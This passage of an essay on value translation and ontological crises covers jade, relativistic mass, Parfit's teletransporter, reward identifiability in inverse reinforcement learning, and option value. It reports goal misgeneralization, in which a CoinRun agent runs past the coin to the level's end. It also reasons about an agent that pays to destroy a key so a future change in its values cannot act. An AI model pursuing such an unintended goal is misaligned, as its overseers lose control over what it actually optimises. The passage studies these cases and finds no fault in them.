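Prices are better evidence of what buyers value than names are. The most expensive nephrite is a creamy white known as "mutton fat", which sold for $3,000 an ounce in 2010, more than gold. The most expensive jadeite is emerald green. So buyers developed a separate taste for jadeite, the new stone, rather than rejecting it or judging it by their old standard for nephrite. Someone who wanted one thing before the crisis may want two things after it, which is easy to overlook when we ask which of two translations is right.

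A similar question later came up about nephrite itself. The most famous source is Hetian in western China, so "Hetian jade" could mean stone from that place or stone of that kind. In 2005 traders began importing very similar white nephrite from Siberia. Barnes reports that some of it is valued as highly as the Chinese stone, and that people now tend to call mutton-fat nephrite "Hetian jade" wherever it comes from.

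LaPorte expects our concepts to become more precise over time. Another reviewer of his book *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that there is any such tendency, or that it would be a good thing. People draw the distinctions they have an interest in, and see no benefit in learning to call birds dinosaurs.

Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same*, points out that Putnam also gave interests a large role. Putnam asked whether a sample of a single isotope of iron is the same substance as ordinary iron, and answered that it may depend on our interests. He noted that iron in nature always contains its isotopes in the same proportions. Someone who wants iron has therefore never had to say which isotopes they want, like the diamond maker that couldn't sort carbon. The mix of isotopes in helium, however,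 varies a lot even on Earth, so two readings of "helium" could already rank two gas wells differently.

### Newton's mass at high speed

Armstrong used inertial mass as his example of a concept with only one real successor, but the philosopher Hartry Field had argued in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) that it has two successors.

Newton's physics includes two principles about mass. A body's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity, and its mass is the same for all observers, however they are moving. In relativity, no quantity satisfies both principles if we measure velocity in the usual way. A body's *rest mass*, m, is the same for all observers, but its momentum is γmv, where v is its speed, c is the speed of light and

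γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

An object's *relativistic mass*, γm, restores the rule that momentum is mass times velocity, but observers moving relative to each other assign it different values.

Field argued that there is no fact about whether Newton meant relativistic mass or rest mass by "mass". Newton's usage fits both well and neither perfectly, so the word partly referred to each. Much of what Newton said is true on either reading. For instance, if two bodies are moving at the same speed, giving the more massive one the same acceleration takes more force. Other statements are true of one quantity and false of the other, and Field held that these were neither true nor false when Newton made them.

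John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in *Against Indeterminacy* (1977) that Newton's "mass" referred to rest mass. The case for rest mass is strong if we translate velocity as well as mass. We can divide the distance a body travels by the time on a clock that travels with it, instead of the time on our own clocks. This gives a velocity of γv, so momentum is rest mass times this velocity, and rest mass satisfies both of Newton's principles. Most physicists now use "mass" to mean rest mass.

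Even if Earman and Fine are right about the word, an agent that values mass may still have a choice to make. Suppose it wants as much mass as possible and can have only one of two lumps of metal. One is at rest, and the other is moving at 0.6 times the speed of light, so γ = 1/√0.64 = 1.25.

| Lump | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | 1.2 kg | 1.2 kg |
| Moving at 0.6c | 1 kg | 1.25 kg |

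The agent takes the lump at rest if it values rest mass and the moving lump if it values relativistic mass. If it had wanted mass because massive things are hard to stop, telling it that rest mass makes the physics simpler wouldn't help.

Under the relativistic reading, some plans that would have made no sense to Newton also become worthwhile. If the agent measures mass from its own point of view, it can make everything in a warehouse a quarter more massive by accelerating away until it is moving at 0.6c. On the other reading, this would use fuel without changing the mass.

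The two readings never agreed exactly. At a thousandth of the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per second, γ exceeds 1 by one part in two million, which adds half a milligram to a kilogram. If the agent must choose between a kilogram moving at that speed and a lump at rest that is 0.3 milligrams heavier, the readings disagree. For a cannonball moving at 300 metres per second, the difference is about one part in two trillion.

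Strictly speaking, the readings weren't choice-equivalent even in Newton's day, since we can always describe two options close enough together for the readings to rank them differently. But nobody could have weighed the lumps precisely enough to tell that they faced such a choice. The agreement about jade, by contrast, was exact for anyone who could buy only nephrite. When agreement is approximate, it can end through more precise measurement or through new materials or machines. Physicists now have such machines, including the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator at CERN near Geneva, where protons have a relativistic mass roughly 7,000 times their rest mass.

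### The traveller to Mars

Most people who want to survive never have to say what survival is. The same body wakes up every morning with the same memories and plans, so wanting the body to go on living and wanting the mind to continue both lead to eating well and looking before crossing the road. But people who write instructions for their doctors in case they fall into a permanent coma have to decide whether they would want their body kept alive without the mind.

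In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a machine that would separate the two more sharply. A traveller who has always spent weeks getting to Mars by spaceship can now use a teletransporter. A scanner on Earth destroys the traveller's brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. It sends the information by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy out of new matter. The person who wakes up on Mars remembers pressing the button and even has the cut on the lip from that morning's shave.

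When the only options were to take the spaceship or stay at home, both readings of survival ranked them the same way. They disagree about the teletransporter. If survival requires the same body, the machine would kill the traveller, who should take the spaceship instead. If it requires only the right psychological connections, the machine is a faster way to travel.

In another version of the story, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages their heart, so they will die within days. They can talk to the copy, who promises to look after their family and finish the book they are writing. The psychological reading now splits as well, since it could mean that the traveller survives if any future person has their memories and plans, or only if exactly one does.

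Parfit thinks there may be no fact, even an undiscoverable one, about whether the traveller survives. He asks us to imagine a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Is it the old club or a new one just like it? If we already know everything the members did, an answer wouldn't tell us anything more about what happened. Parfit calls a question like this *empty*. To support the idea that questions about a person's survival can be empty too, he describes a series of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of a person's cells with exact duplicates. It is hard to believe that the person dies at some precise percentage.

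The traveller still has to decide whether to press the button, so the question is not idle by James's test. A question can therefore be empty, in the sense that every answer describes the same events, and still need an answer before someone can act.

Parfit recommends asking what the traveller has reason to care about, instead of whether the traveller survives. He thinks what matters is psychological connection, whatever causes it, so being destroyed and copied is about as good as ordinary survival. But someone who cares about their body can accept Parfit's full description of what happens and still take the spaceship instead of being copied.

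Computers that could run copies of people's minds would raise these questions for many people at once. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Dai points out that a person can be selfish just by favouring whatever is labelled "self" in their picture of the world. A machine that modelled the world as particles would have no such label, so it would need a detailed description of itself to be selfish.

One reader of the post thought that copying minds would also cause trouble for anyone who wants to weigh everyone's views equally. If a voter makes a thousand copies, "one person, one vote" could give them one vote or a thousand.

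### From new instruments to new options

In 1700, no jade purchase had ever involved a stone that fit only one of the descriptions "nephrite" and "stone as fine as nephrite". A buyer would still have been wrong to conclude from this that the two meant the same thing. In 1991 the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin warned against a similar mistake about scientific theories.

Two theories are *empirically equivalent* if they predict exactly the same observations. Many philosophers had supposed that every theory has such rivals, so that evidence alone could never tell us which to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes Laudan and Leplin's reply. What we can observe depends on our instruments and methods, and we keep developing new ones. A theory also predicts observations only with the help of other assumptions, such as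 how an instrument works, and these change too. Two theories that make the same predictions now may therefore make different ones later, so any judgement that they are empirically equivalent applies only to a particular state of science.

We can make the same argument about values by replacing observations with options:

1. A value translation recommends nothing by itself. The agent also needs an option set and a model of what each option would lead to.
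2. The option set grows as the agent gains abilities, and the model changes as the agent learns.
3. Two translations that recommend the same choices from one option set, under one model, may recommend different choices from a larger set or under a better model.
4. A judgement that two translations are choice-equivalent therefore applies only to a particular option set and model.

The option set for jade changed when merchants began selling a second stone. With mass, the model changed before the option set did. Nobody in 1905 could accelerate a kilogram of metal to 0.6c, but anyone who understood relativity could work out that the two readings of "mass" would give different values for it. Building a teletransporter would change the option set again.

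The parallel fails once the tie has ended. An instrument that separates two theories also gives evidence against at least one of them. But a buyer faced with a crate of jadeite has to ask which stone they want, and the crate gives no evidence for either answer.

Laudan and Leplin also argued, without relying on new instruments, that evidence can support one theory better than another even if both make the same predictions. One of them might follow from a more general theory that has had other successes. Values can support each other in a similar way. People who ask their doctors to let them die if they fall into a permanent coma have already shown that they don't value the body's survival for its own sake. That gives them some reason to favour the psychological reading before a teletransporter exists. It doesn't settle the matter, because they might think that survival requires both the body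 and the mind.

Pablo Acuña and Dennis Dieks replied to the argument from new instruments. They accept that a later discovery *may* break a tie between two theories, but point out that this doesn't show that one will. Step 3 likewise gives us reason not to assume that two translations will always agree, but no reason to expect any particular pair to disagree. To judge whether a particular pair will disagree, we have to look at why they agree now.

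Some ties exist because the theories contain a term that doesn't affect their predictions. Newton believed in absolute space, which would give everything an absolute velocity. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that Newton's theory predicts the same observations whether we assume the solar system is at rest in absolute space or moving through it at a constant velocity.

Acuña argues in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence* that van Fraassen's versions of Newton's theory, which differ only in absolute velocity, aren't real rivals. None of the theory's predictions depend on absolute velocity, which strongly suggests that the term stands for nothing physical. Twentieth-century mathematicians and physicists reformulated the theory without it. In their version, acceleration is still well defined, but it makes no sense to ask whether something is in the same place as it was a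 minute ago, so van Fraassen's rivals can no longer be distinguished.

This suggests that when no possible option could separate two translations, they may differ only in an empty term, like a utility function and a rescaled version of it. But a term that doesn't affect predicted observations can still affect choices. Suppose an agent wants to keep a statue at absolute rest. It will keep the statue still relative to the solar system if it believes the solar system is at rest, but if it believes the solar system is moving, it will launch the statue in the opposite direction at the same speed. Both versions of Newton's theory predict the same observations, so the agent could never find out which was right. If it adopts the reformulated theory, it will have an ontological crisis, because nothing in its new model corresponds to absolute rest.

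Another reply to Laudan and Leplin is that when one tie ends, there will be others. A theory stays in doubt as long as it always has some equivalent rival, even if the rival changes. The history of jade fits this pattern. Buyers learned to tell jadeite from nephrite, and then Siberian nephrite raised the question of what they meant by "Hetian jade".

The philosopher Philip Kitcher's answer to such worries about science is "give us a rival explanation", so that we can consider whether it is serious enough to shake our confidence. Until someone produces one, the mere possibility of rivals is no reason to give up a good theory. An agent could likewise ignore rival translations of its values until somebody states one. That would have worked well for a jade buyer in 1700, who had nothing to lose by waiting until there was another stone to consider. It would be riskier for the traveller to Mars,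 who, on the bodily reading, would die on the first trip and couldn't consider an objection raised afterwards.

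## How do new abilities break the agreement?

A and B differ only about a square the agent has never entered, so a key to the locked door would end their agreement. But two translations can also differ about things the agent has produced thousands of times, such as the red cubes and blue eggs that the lever dropped with equal probability. In that case, a new ability can break their agreement by changing the proportion of cubes to eggs.

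### A button with two results

Suppose an agent can press a button or leave it alone. Leaving it alone is worth 0. Pressing it produces X or Y with equal probability. The "even" reward function values X and Y at 1 each, and the "uneven" one values X at 10 and Y at −8. A press is worth 1 on average under both, so the agent presses the button under either. Then a new tool makes the button produce Y every time. A press is still worth 1 under the even reward function but −8 under the uneven one, so an agent with the uneven one should now leave the button alone.

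The choice of −8 was arbitrary. If we give Y any value L and X the value 2 − L, a press of the old button is still worth 1. A press of the new button, which makes Y certain, is worth L. So the agent's past behaviour is compatible with every possible value of the new button.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this in their 2023 paper. Given any reward function and any change in the dynamics, one can choose any expected reward for each action whose results the change affects. There is always another reward function that gives those actions exactly the chosen expected rewards under the new dynamics, while giving every policy its old value under the present dynamics.

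To prove this, we need to find values for each changed action's possible results that satisfy two equations. One fixes their average under the old probabilities, and the other fixes it under the new ones. The equations could conflict only if one list of probabilities were a multiple of the other. Since both lists add up to one, they would then be the same list, and the action's results wouldn't have changed.

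The diamond maker that can't sort isotopes is in a similar position, with ordinary diamonds as X, carbon-14 diamonds as Y and a machine for sorting isotopes as the tool.

Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny change in the dynamics can break the agreement. They imagine an agent on a grid with a slippery floor. When it steps right, it is equally likely to land in the square directly to the right or in either of the squares diagonally above and below that side, and it slips the same way in other directions. Two rewards can be equivalent on this floor and exact opposites on a dry one. For example, one reward could give 1 for landing in any of the three squares on the right and −1 for any of the three on the left. The other could give −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal square on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. A step to the right is worth 1 on average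 under both. On a dry floor the agent always lands where it aims, so under the second reward it now does better to step left.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the theorem puts no limit on how large the rewards can be. Suppose the chance of Y rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. For a press to be worth 1 before this change and −1 after it, we would have to value X at 101 and Y at −99. The smaller the change, the more extreme the values have to be, and they must still cancel almost perfectly under the old dynamics. If every result is worth between −10 and 10, moving one percentage point of probability from one result to another changes an action's value by at most 0.2. Under both the even and the uneven rewards, pressing remains the better choice until the chance of Y passes 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

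How seriously two translations can come into conflict depends on how differently they value the results that the agent can't yet produce separately. A slightly better filter won't cause serious conflict between two definitions of diamond that differ over a trace of carbon-14. But a new ability could cause one between two definitions of a person if one definition gave great weight to something that the other ignored.

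A change in the agent's patience can have the same effect as a change in its tools. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can go straight to its destination or stop on the way. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9, so each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. We can add 90 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract 100 from the reward for the next step. The later loss is discounted to 90, so the two changes cancel. If the discount factor rises to 0.99, the loss counts as 99, and stopping is worth 9 less than under the original reward. A discount factor can represent the chance that the agent will still be running at the next step, so making the agent more reliable could end the agreement between two rewards.

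### What if the reward depends only on the action?

The theorem requires a reward that can depend on the state an action leads to. If the reward depends only on the present state and the action, the reward for pressing the button stays the same when the button starts producing Y. Skalse and colleagues point out that reward then can't be moved between an action's possible results, though some potential shaping usually remains possible.

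The problem remains even if we add extra states, a textbook method for turning rewards that depend on results into rewards that don't. In the button case, "having just received X" and "having just received Y" become states with their own rewards. The uneven reward gives them 10 and −8, and it still agrees with the even one until the tool arrives.

The restriction does greatly reduce the number of rivals. In a world with ten states and three actions, a reward that depends on the state, the action and the result consists of 10 × 3 × 10 = 300 numbers, while one that depends only on the state and the action consists of 30. If we know exactly how often a slightly noisy agent takes each action in each state, we get two independent comparisons per state, or 20 equations in all. These leave 280 of the 300 numbers free in the first case and 10 of the 30 in the second.

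Some reward functions agree under all possible dynamics but still differ. Skalse and Abate give an example that we can adapt to the button. Suppose pressing it is the only thing that earns a reward. One reward function gives 1 for X and ½ for Y, and another gives ½ for X and 1 for Y. Whatever the odds of X and Y, pressing more often is better, so both functions rank all policies in the same order. They would disagree about a choice between a future containing X and one containing Y, but the agent never gets that choice, whatever the odds.

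If the agent can also set the button to X or Y before pressing it, the two functions disagree, because the agent now has a choice that the old states and actions didn't include. Their agreement is therefore temporary if we count control of the button as a possible new ability, and permanent if we assume the button can only change by itself.

### Watching the same expert in different worlds

Researchers have also obtained the opposite kind of result, in which new dynamics help to identify a reward. This work belongs to *inverse reinforcement learning*, which aims to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Researchers usually call the observed agent the expert. New dynamics help by adding equations. If one world gives 20 equations for 30 unknown numbers, a second world might give the rest.

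Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose which worlds to put the agent in. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on another square, y, and go through y whenever this doesn't make the route longer. We can't tell which is true from the first maze. Moving the walls shows that y does have some value. Another maze shows that the agent prefers y if it can get there in four steps or fewer while x is at least eleven steps away, which gives us some information about their relative values.

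An observer with complete control over the dynamics can identify a whole reward function in few experiments. Amin and Singh assume that the reward depends only on the state. Their method first finds the best state through a knockout tournament. The observer pairs the states and lets the expert choose between staying in one and moving to the other. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half of the remaining candidates. The observer finds the worst state in the same way.

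The remaining step measures the other states' values with gambles, much as Ramsey measured utility. For each of these states, the expert chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds after each choice, halving the range of odds at which the expert could be indifferent. With 100 states, finding the best and the worst takes about seven experiments each, and ten more locate all the other values to within a thousandth of the difference between the best and worst values.

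These experiments can't detect a change of scale or an added constant. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability, and say that reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in every environment are not really "different". They use *experimental* unidentifiability for ambiguity that another experiment could remove. Their distinction is close to the one between permanent and temporary agreement. They accept the wide version of the decision-relevance criterion but not the strict one, because two rewards that agree in the present maze can still differ.

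Another test used observers who could only build walls, on a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

Two worlds can be enough if the expert's behaviour is noisy in a known way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study experts who usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones, with a probability that depends on how much worse they are. Formally, such an expert maximizes reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, and λ is the size of the bonus. If π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, the reward for that action must have the form

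f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (the average of v over the states that may follow).

Here v(s) is the total value of being in state s, including everything the expert expects to gain later. The behaviour determines π but doesn't constrain v, so for any v we choose, the formula gives a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly. In a world with ten states, v consists of ten numbers, the same ten that were left free in the earlier count.

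The expert's choices reflect both present and future rewards. Suppose someone walks through a garden to a café every day. We can't tell whether they like the garden or the café. If the path from the garden to the café closes and they still go to the garden, they must like the garden. But if the path only gets a new surface, observing them in this second environment doesn't help us tell which they like.

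Cao and colleagues make this precise by asking whether a v for each world could account for the same change in the reward. If this is possible only when at least one v is the same in every state, the two worlds determine the reward function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the failure in terms of shaping. We can't identify the reward if a potential in each world can make the shaped rewards identical.

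In practice, we have only a limited number of observations, so it also matters how different the worlds are. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) measures this with *principal angles*, which extend the idea of the angle between two planes to spaces with more dimensions. The smallest angle between two sets of dynamics is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward never matters in either world. The larger the second smallest angle is, the better the reward we learn from the two experts will work in a new world. If the two sets of dynamics are nearly the same, all the angles are small and a little noise in the data can lead to large mistakes.

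These findings don't contradict the theorem about the button, because they assume that the reward doesn't depend on an action's result. If the reward does depend on it, each world still gives 20 equations, but there are 300 unknown numbers. For a button with two results, we need two different mixtures of X and Y. For a button with twenty results, we need twenty suitably different mixtures, and until we have them, the translations could still disagree on a new one.

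### Choosing which worlds to watch

Expert demonstrations are often hard to get, while changing the environment can be easy. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore ask which environments an observer should choose to learn the most from a few demonstrations. Their observer goes through a fixed list of environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then always picks the environment that should reveal the most about the most uncertain parts of the reward.

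After the initial phase, the proven bound on the worst loss in any world on the list falls by about half each time the number of demonstrations the observer has seen doubles. The length of the list affects how long the initial phase must be, but not the rate of improvement afterwards.

One test used sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares, three of which were goals. Without the initial phase, the observer needed only 20 demonstrations to do as well as an observer who went through the mazes in turn and saw 100. The version with the initial phase caught up after about 60. The proof doesn't cover the version that produced the fivefold saving, although the researchers suspect that the proof requires a longer initial phase than necessary.

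The observer often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. These mazes still provide evidence about what the expert wants, because the expert wanders at random in them, which shows that it values all the squares within reach equally.

In another test, the observer learned from demonstrations in ten artificial worlds with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested it on 1,000 new worlds. The table gives the worst loss compared with the expert, multiplied by 100. In the middle column, the training worlds all differed from one another to about the same degree, while in the last column some were nearly alike and others very different.

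| How the observer learned | Evenly varied worlds | Unevenly varied worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Chose worlds from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Chose worlds after an initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Went through the worlds in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learned a reward from one world | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied the expert's actions from one world | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing worlds carefully helped a lot when many of them were nearly the same, but hardly at all when they were all about equally different. In the last two rows, a reward learned from only one world did worse than plain copying of behaviour. This is more surprising, because researchers often prefer learning a reward on the grounds that it should still apply when the surroundings change. But the learned reward was one of many that fitted that world, and the others would have led to different actions elsewhere.

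Villin and colleagues also prove a limit on what an observer can learn. In a world that isn't on the list, the possible loss has two parts. One shrinks as the observer sees more demonstrations. The other comes from parts of the reward that don't affect the expert's behaviour in any listed world, so more demonstrations can't reduce it. For example, if every listed world contains a locked door, demonstrations can't show the observer how much the expert values the room behind it.

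### The coin at the end of the level

A well-known experiment shows this kind of change in an artificial agent. In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

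In every training level, the same run had been best for both "get the coin" and "get to the end", so more training of the same kind wouldn't have separated the two goals. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps, and every coin was at the right-hand end.

Varying the training levels helps. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels, and the more often they did this, the less often the agent ran past the coin. The variation doesn't have to cover every case the agent will meet. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find it anywhere in the level. The training didn't guarantee this result, since "search the last fifth of the level" would have fitted it just as well, but looking for the coin was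 evidently easier for the agent to learn.

But a trainer who moves coins at random may rarely produce a level that distinguishes getting the coin from running to the end. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of a thousand. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 10 points in that level, so its average falls by at most a hundredth of a point. Training that rewards a high average is unlikely to correct such a small fault.

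*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a different training aim, *minimax regret*, which is to make the agent's largest regret in any level as small as possible. An agent's *regret* in a level is the best possible score there minus the agent's own. In the example, the agent that always runs to the end has a regret of up to 10 in the unusual level, however rare such levels are. Finding the largest regret requires searching for levels where the agent does badly. For a skilled agent with the wrong goal, those are the levels where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different places.

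This works if there is a right goal to compare the agent with. The trainers could calculate regret because they had a score for the coin in the new levels too. But "get the coin" was the right goal only because the trainers had it in mind. If they had given the 10 points for touching the wall instead, the old levels would have been exactly the same, and the agent that ran to the end would have learned the right goal.

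*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained with a method called ACE, for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". Concept extrapolation is Armstrong's term for extending an old concept to new cases. The agent continued to learn in new levels with the coin in other places, and it learned to collect the coin even though it got no information about rewards there. The agent could learn from these levels that the coin and the end of the level were different things, but not which of them the trainers wanted. Something in the design of the method or the agent must have favoured the coin, and this happened to match what the trainers had in mind.

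### An expert who has no answer

All these methods try to recover an answer that somebody already has. The expert in Villin and colleagues' mazes follows the same reward function in every maze. The people who built CoinRun wanted the agent to get the coin all along. But an agent in an ontological crisis may be the only expert on its own values, and it may never have had an answer to the question its new ability raises.

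We can't detect this by watching the agent in one world. According to Cao and colleagues' formula, any behaviour that gives every action some chance of being chosen fits a family of reward functions. An expert who makes every decision by tossing a coin will therefore seem to have values, even if it only values everything equally. Amin and Singh point out a related problem with experts who always choose a best action. If such an expert is indifferent to everything, every action is a best action, so it may do anything. No series of experiments can therefore rule out that the expert is indifferent and just happens to behave as if it had preferences.

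Watching an agent in several worlds can sometimes show that no single reward explains its behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that if two worlds are different enough, the reward that fits both is either fixed up to a constant or "does not exist". Suppose a noisy expert presses the fair button 73 per cent of the time, which implies a value of 1 if λ is 1. It presses a button that always gives X just as often, and one that always gives Y half the time. X would then have to be worth 1 and Y nothing. But then the fair button, which gives X or Y with equal chance, would be worth ½, and the expert should press it only 62 per cent of the time. No values for X and Y explain all three results. The expert might be making up an answer each time, or our model of its noise might be wrong.

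Consistent behaviour doesn't prove that the expert had an answer from the start, though. Suppose the button's owner has never thought about Y on its own. On the day the tool arrives, she decides that Y is worth −8, and she never changes her mind. From then on, every experiment will confirm that she values X at 10 and Y at −8, and these values also fit every press she made before the tool arrived. The record of her choices would be exactly the same if, instead of deciding on her value for Y that day, she had discovered a dislike that she'd had all along.

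Some methods allow for values that change. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) show how to find the reward function that explains a series of choices with the fewest changes over time. They argue that steadier rewards are easier to interpret and probably closer to the real structure of a task. That is sensible when we want to predict someone's behaviour. But we can explain the owner's choices without any change in her values, so with this approach we would conclude that she had always valued Y at −8. Shehab and colleagues also say that there is generally no consensus on how to pick one reward from those that fit.

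Her feelings might show whether she discovered her preference or decided on it, just as hope and regret can distinguish A from B before the door opens. She probably discovered a dislike she already had if she had been sorry every time she got Y, but more likely decided if she had paid no attention to which one she got.

The same question arises about a whole market in the history of jade. A dealer with records of every sale after 1784 could have worked out how much buyers would pay for green jadeite. But the dealer couldn't have told from those records whether buyers in 1700 already wanted such a stone without knowing that it existed, or whether their grandchildren acquired the taste by seeing it.

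The difference may not matter much to an observer, since someone who wants to serve the owner well from now on can use −8 in either case. It matters much more to the owner on the day the tool arrives. If she already has an answer, she can get it wrong, and she should look for evidence about what she has cared about so far. If she has none, even a careful search of her past choices will show only that pressing the old button was worth 1. The tool shows her that the even and uneven translations lead to different actions, but it gives her no evidence for either, unlike the new instruments in Laudan and Leplin's argument.

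## Do future options already count in present choices?

The button's owner found out only when the tool arrived that the even and uneven translations disagreed. If she had heard about the tool a year earlier, she could have acted then. Under the even translation she would have had no reason to interfere, but under the uneven one she would have accepted a loss of up to 1 for every future press to keep the old button.

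A defender of the strict decision-relevance criterion can build an argument on cases like this. The worry about new options is that the criterion treats two translations as the same until a new ability shows that they weren't. The defender can reply with a dilemma:

1. The agent either can or can't foresee the new option.
2. If it can, translations that disagree about the option usually disagree already about whether to create it, protect it or destroy it. They were never choice-equivalent over the agent's policies, so the criterion counted them as different all along.
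3. If it can't, the difference between the translations can't guide anything the agent does now, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring it.

If this is right, new options give us no reason to look beyond the choices that the agent already has.

### The price of a key

Put the agent in square 4 of the corridor, worth 4 under both translations, in front of the locked door to square 5, worth 5 under A and 3 under B. Someone offers the agent a key that costs 0.1 and opens the door with probability p. Under A the agent will move on if the door opens and stay put if it doesn't, so buying the key is worth

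4 + p − 0.1,

and declining is worth 4. The agent buys when p exceeds 0.1. Under B it would stay in square 4 even with the door open, so buying is worth 3.9 whatever p is, and it never buys. The translations disagree today, while the door is still locked.

If p is 0.05, the agent declines the key under both translations. But suppose the door has a small chance, q, of opening by itself. The agent's policy must then include what to do if the door opens. The plan "go through if it opens" is worth 4 + q under A and 4 − q under B, while the plan "stay here whatever happens" is worth 4 under both. The translations therefore rank these two plans in opposite orders, however small q is.

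The dilemma therefore holds for policies, but only sometimes for what the agent does before the door opens. An agent with A and an agent with B might both stand in square 4 for years, with different plans for what to do when the door opens, and it might never open.

The general principle is standard in decision theory. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes an agent's future as a tree that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes. At each position in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries it could bring about by its choice of strategy. An agent that maximizes expected utility values the position at the expected utility of the best lottery in that set. Square 4 with a key is therefore a different position from square 4 without one, and the value of having the key there under A already includes a share of the value of square 5.

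The same calculation applies to protecting an option. If the agent already has a working key that will rust away without oil, it will pay almost 1 for the oil under A and nothing under B.

Whether an agent has reason to destroy an option can depend on whether its utilities might change. An agent that is certain to keep B has no use for the key, but no reason to destroy it either, since it can leave the door alone. Tarsney assumes, as is usual, that agents are certain their utilities won't change, but an agent in an ontological crisis can't be so sure. Suppose that it has B and a working key, and thinks there is a one in four chance that it will adopt A before it next reaches the door. If it does adopt A, it will walk into square 5, which B values at 1 less than square 4. Under B, that is an expected loss of 0.25, so the agent would give up as much as 0.25 in utility to have the key melted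 down.

The same doubt makes the key less attractive under A. If there is an even chance that the agent will have switched to B by the time it tries the door, the key gains the agent only p/2 on average, so the agent should buy it only when p exceeds 0.2. A foreseen option therefore affects present choices, but how much depends on which translation the agent expects to follow when the option becomes available.

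### Menus and irreversible choices

Economists have studied how people value options they may never use. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses a set of options, or menu, now and picks one option from it later. Someone has a preference for flexibility if they always like a menu at least as much as any smaller menu made from it.

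Someone who knows exactly what they will want should value a menu as highly as its best item. Combining two menus then gives one exactly as good as the better of the two. Kreps allows the combined menu to be strictly better than both. Suppose a diner books a restaurant on Monday for Friday. By Friday she is equally likely to want fish or steak, and the dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other 4. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 7 on average. One that serves both is worth 10, because she can order whichever she wants.

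Kreps found the conditions under which we can describe any such ranking of menus as if the person were unsure of their future tastes. The value of a menu X is then

V(X) = the sum, over all moods s, of the highest U(x, s) for any x in X.

In this formula, U(x, s) combines how likely a mood is with how strong it is. If the diner will pay a dollar to keep steak on the menu, she may expect a mild wish for it on most Fridays or a craving on a few. We can't tell which from her choice of restaurant. Ahn and Sarver (2021) show that we can separate the two if we also observe how often she orders each dish. This gives the defender of the strict criterion a little support, because choices about menus already contain information about later choices. But part of the information appears only when she makes those later choices.

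An agent with A or B isn't like the diner, because it knows what it would do with the key. It values the menu {square 4, square 5} at 5 under A and at 4 under B. (An agent unsure which translation was right would resemble her, and might pay to keep both squares open until it knew more.)

The other theory behind the dilemma concerns irreversible actions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop wild land if we may later learn more about its value. Suppose a dam in a valley would be worth 6. The untouched valley is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing, and we will find out which next year. If we had to decide for good today, we would build, because 6 is more than the untouched valley's average value of 5. If we can wait a year at no cost, we will keep the valley if it is worth 10 and build the dam if it is worth nothing,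 which gives us 8 on average. Someone who ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at only 6, the worth of a dam built a year late. The difference of 2 is the valley's *quasi-option value*. It exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk, since all the calculations use plain averages.

The argument requires that we get the information whether or not we build. Hanemann (1985) calls this condition "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. If we could learn what the valley was worth only by developing part of it, we would learn nothing about its worth by waiting.

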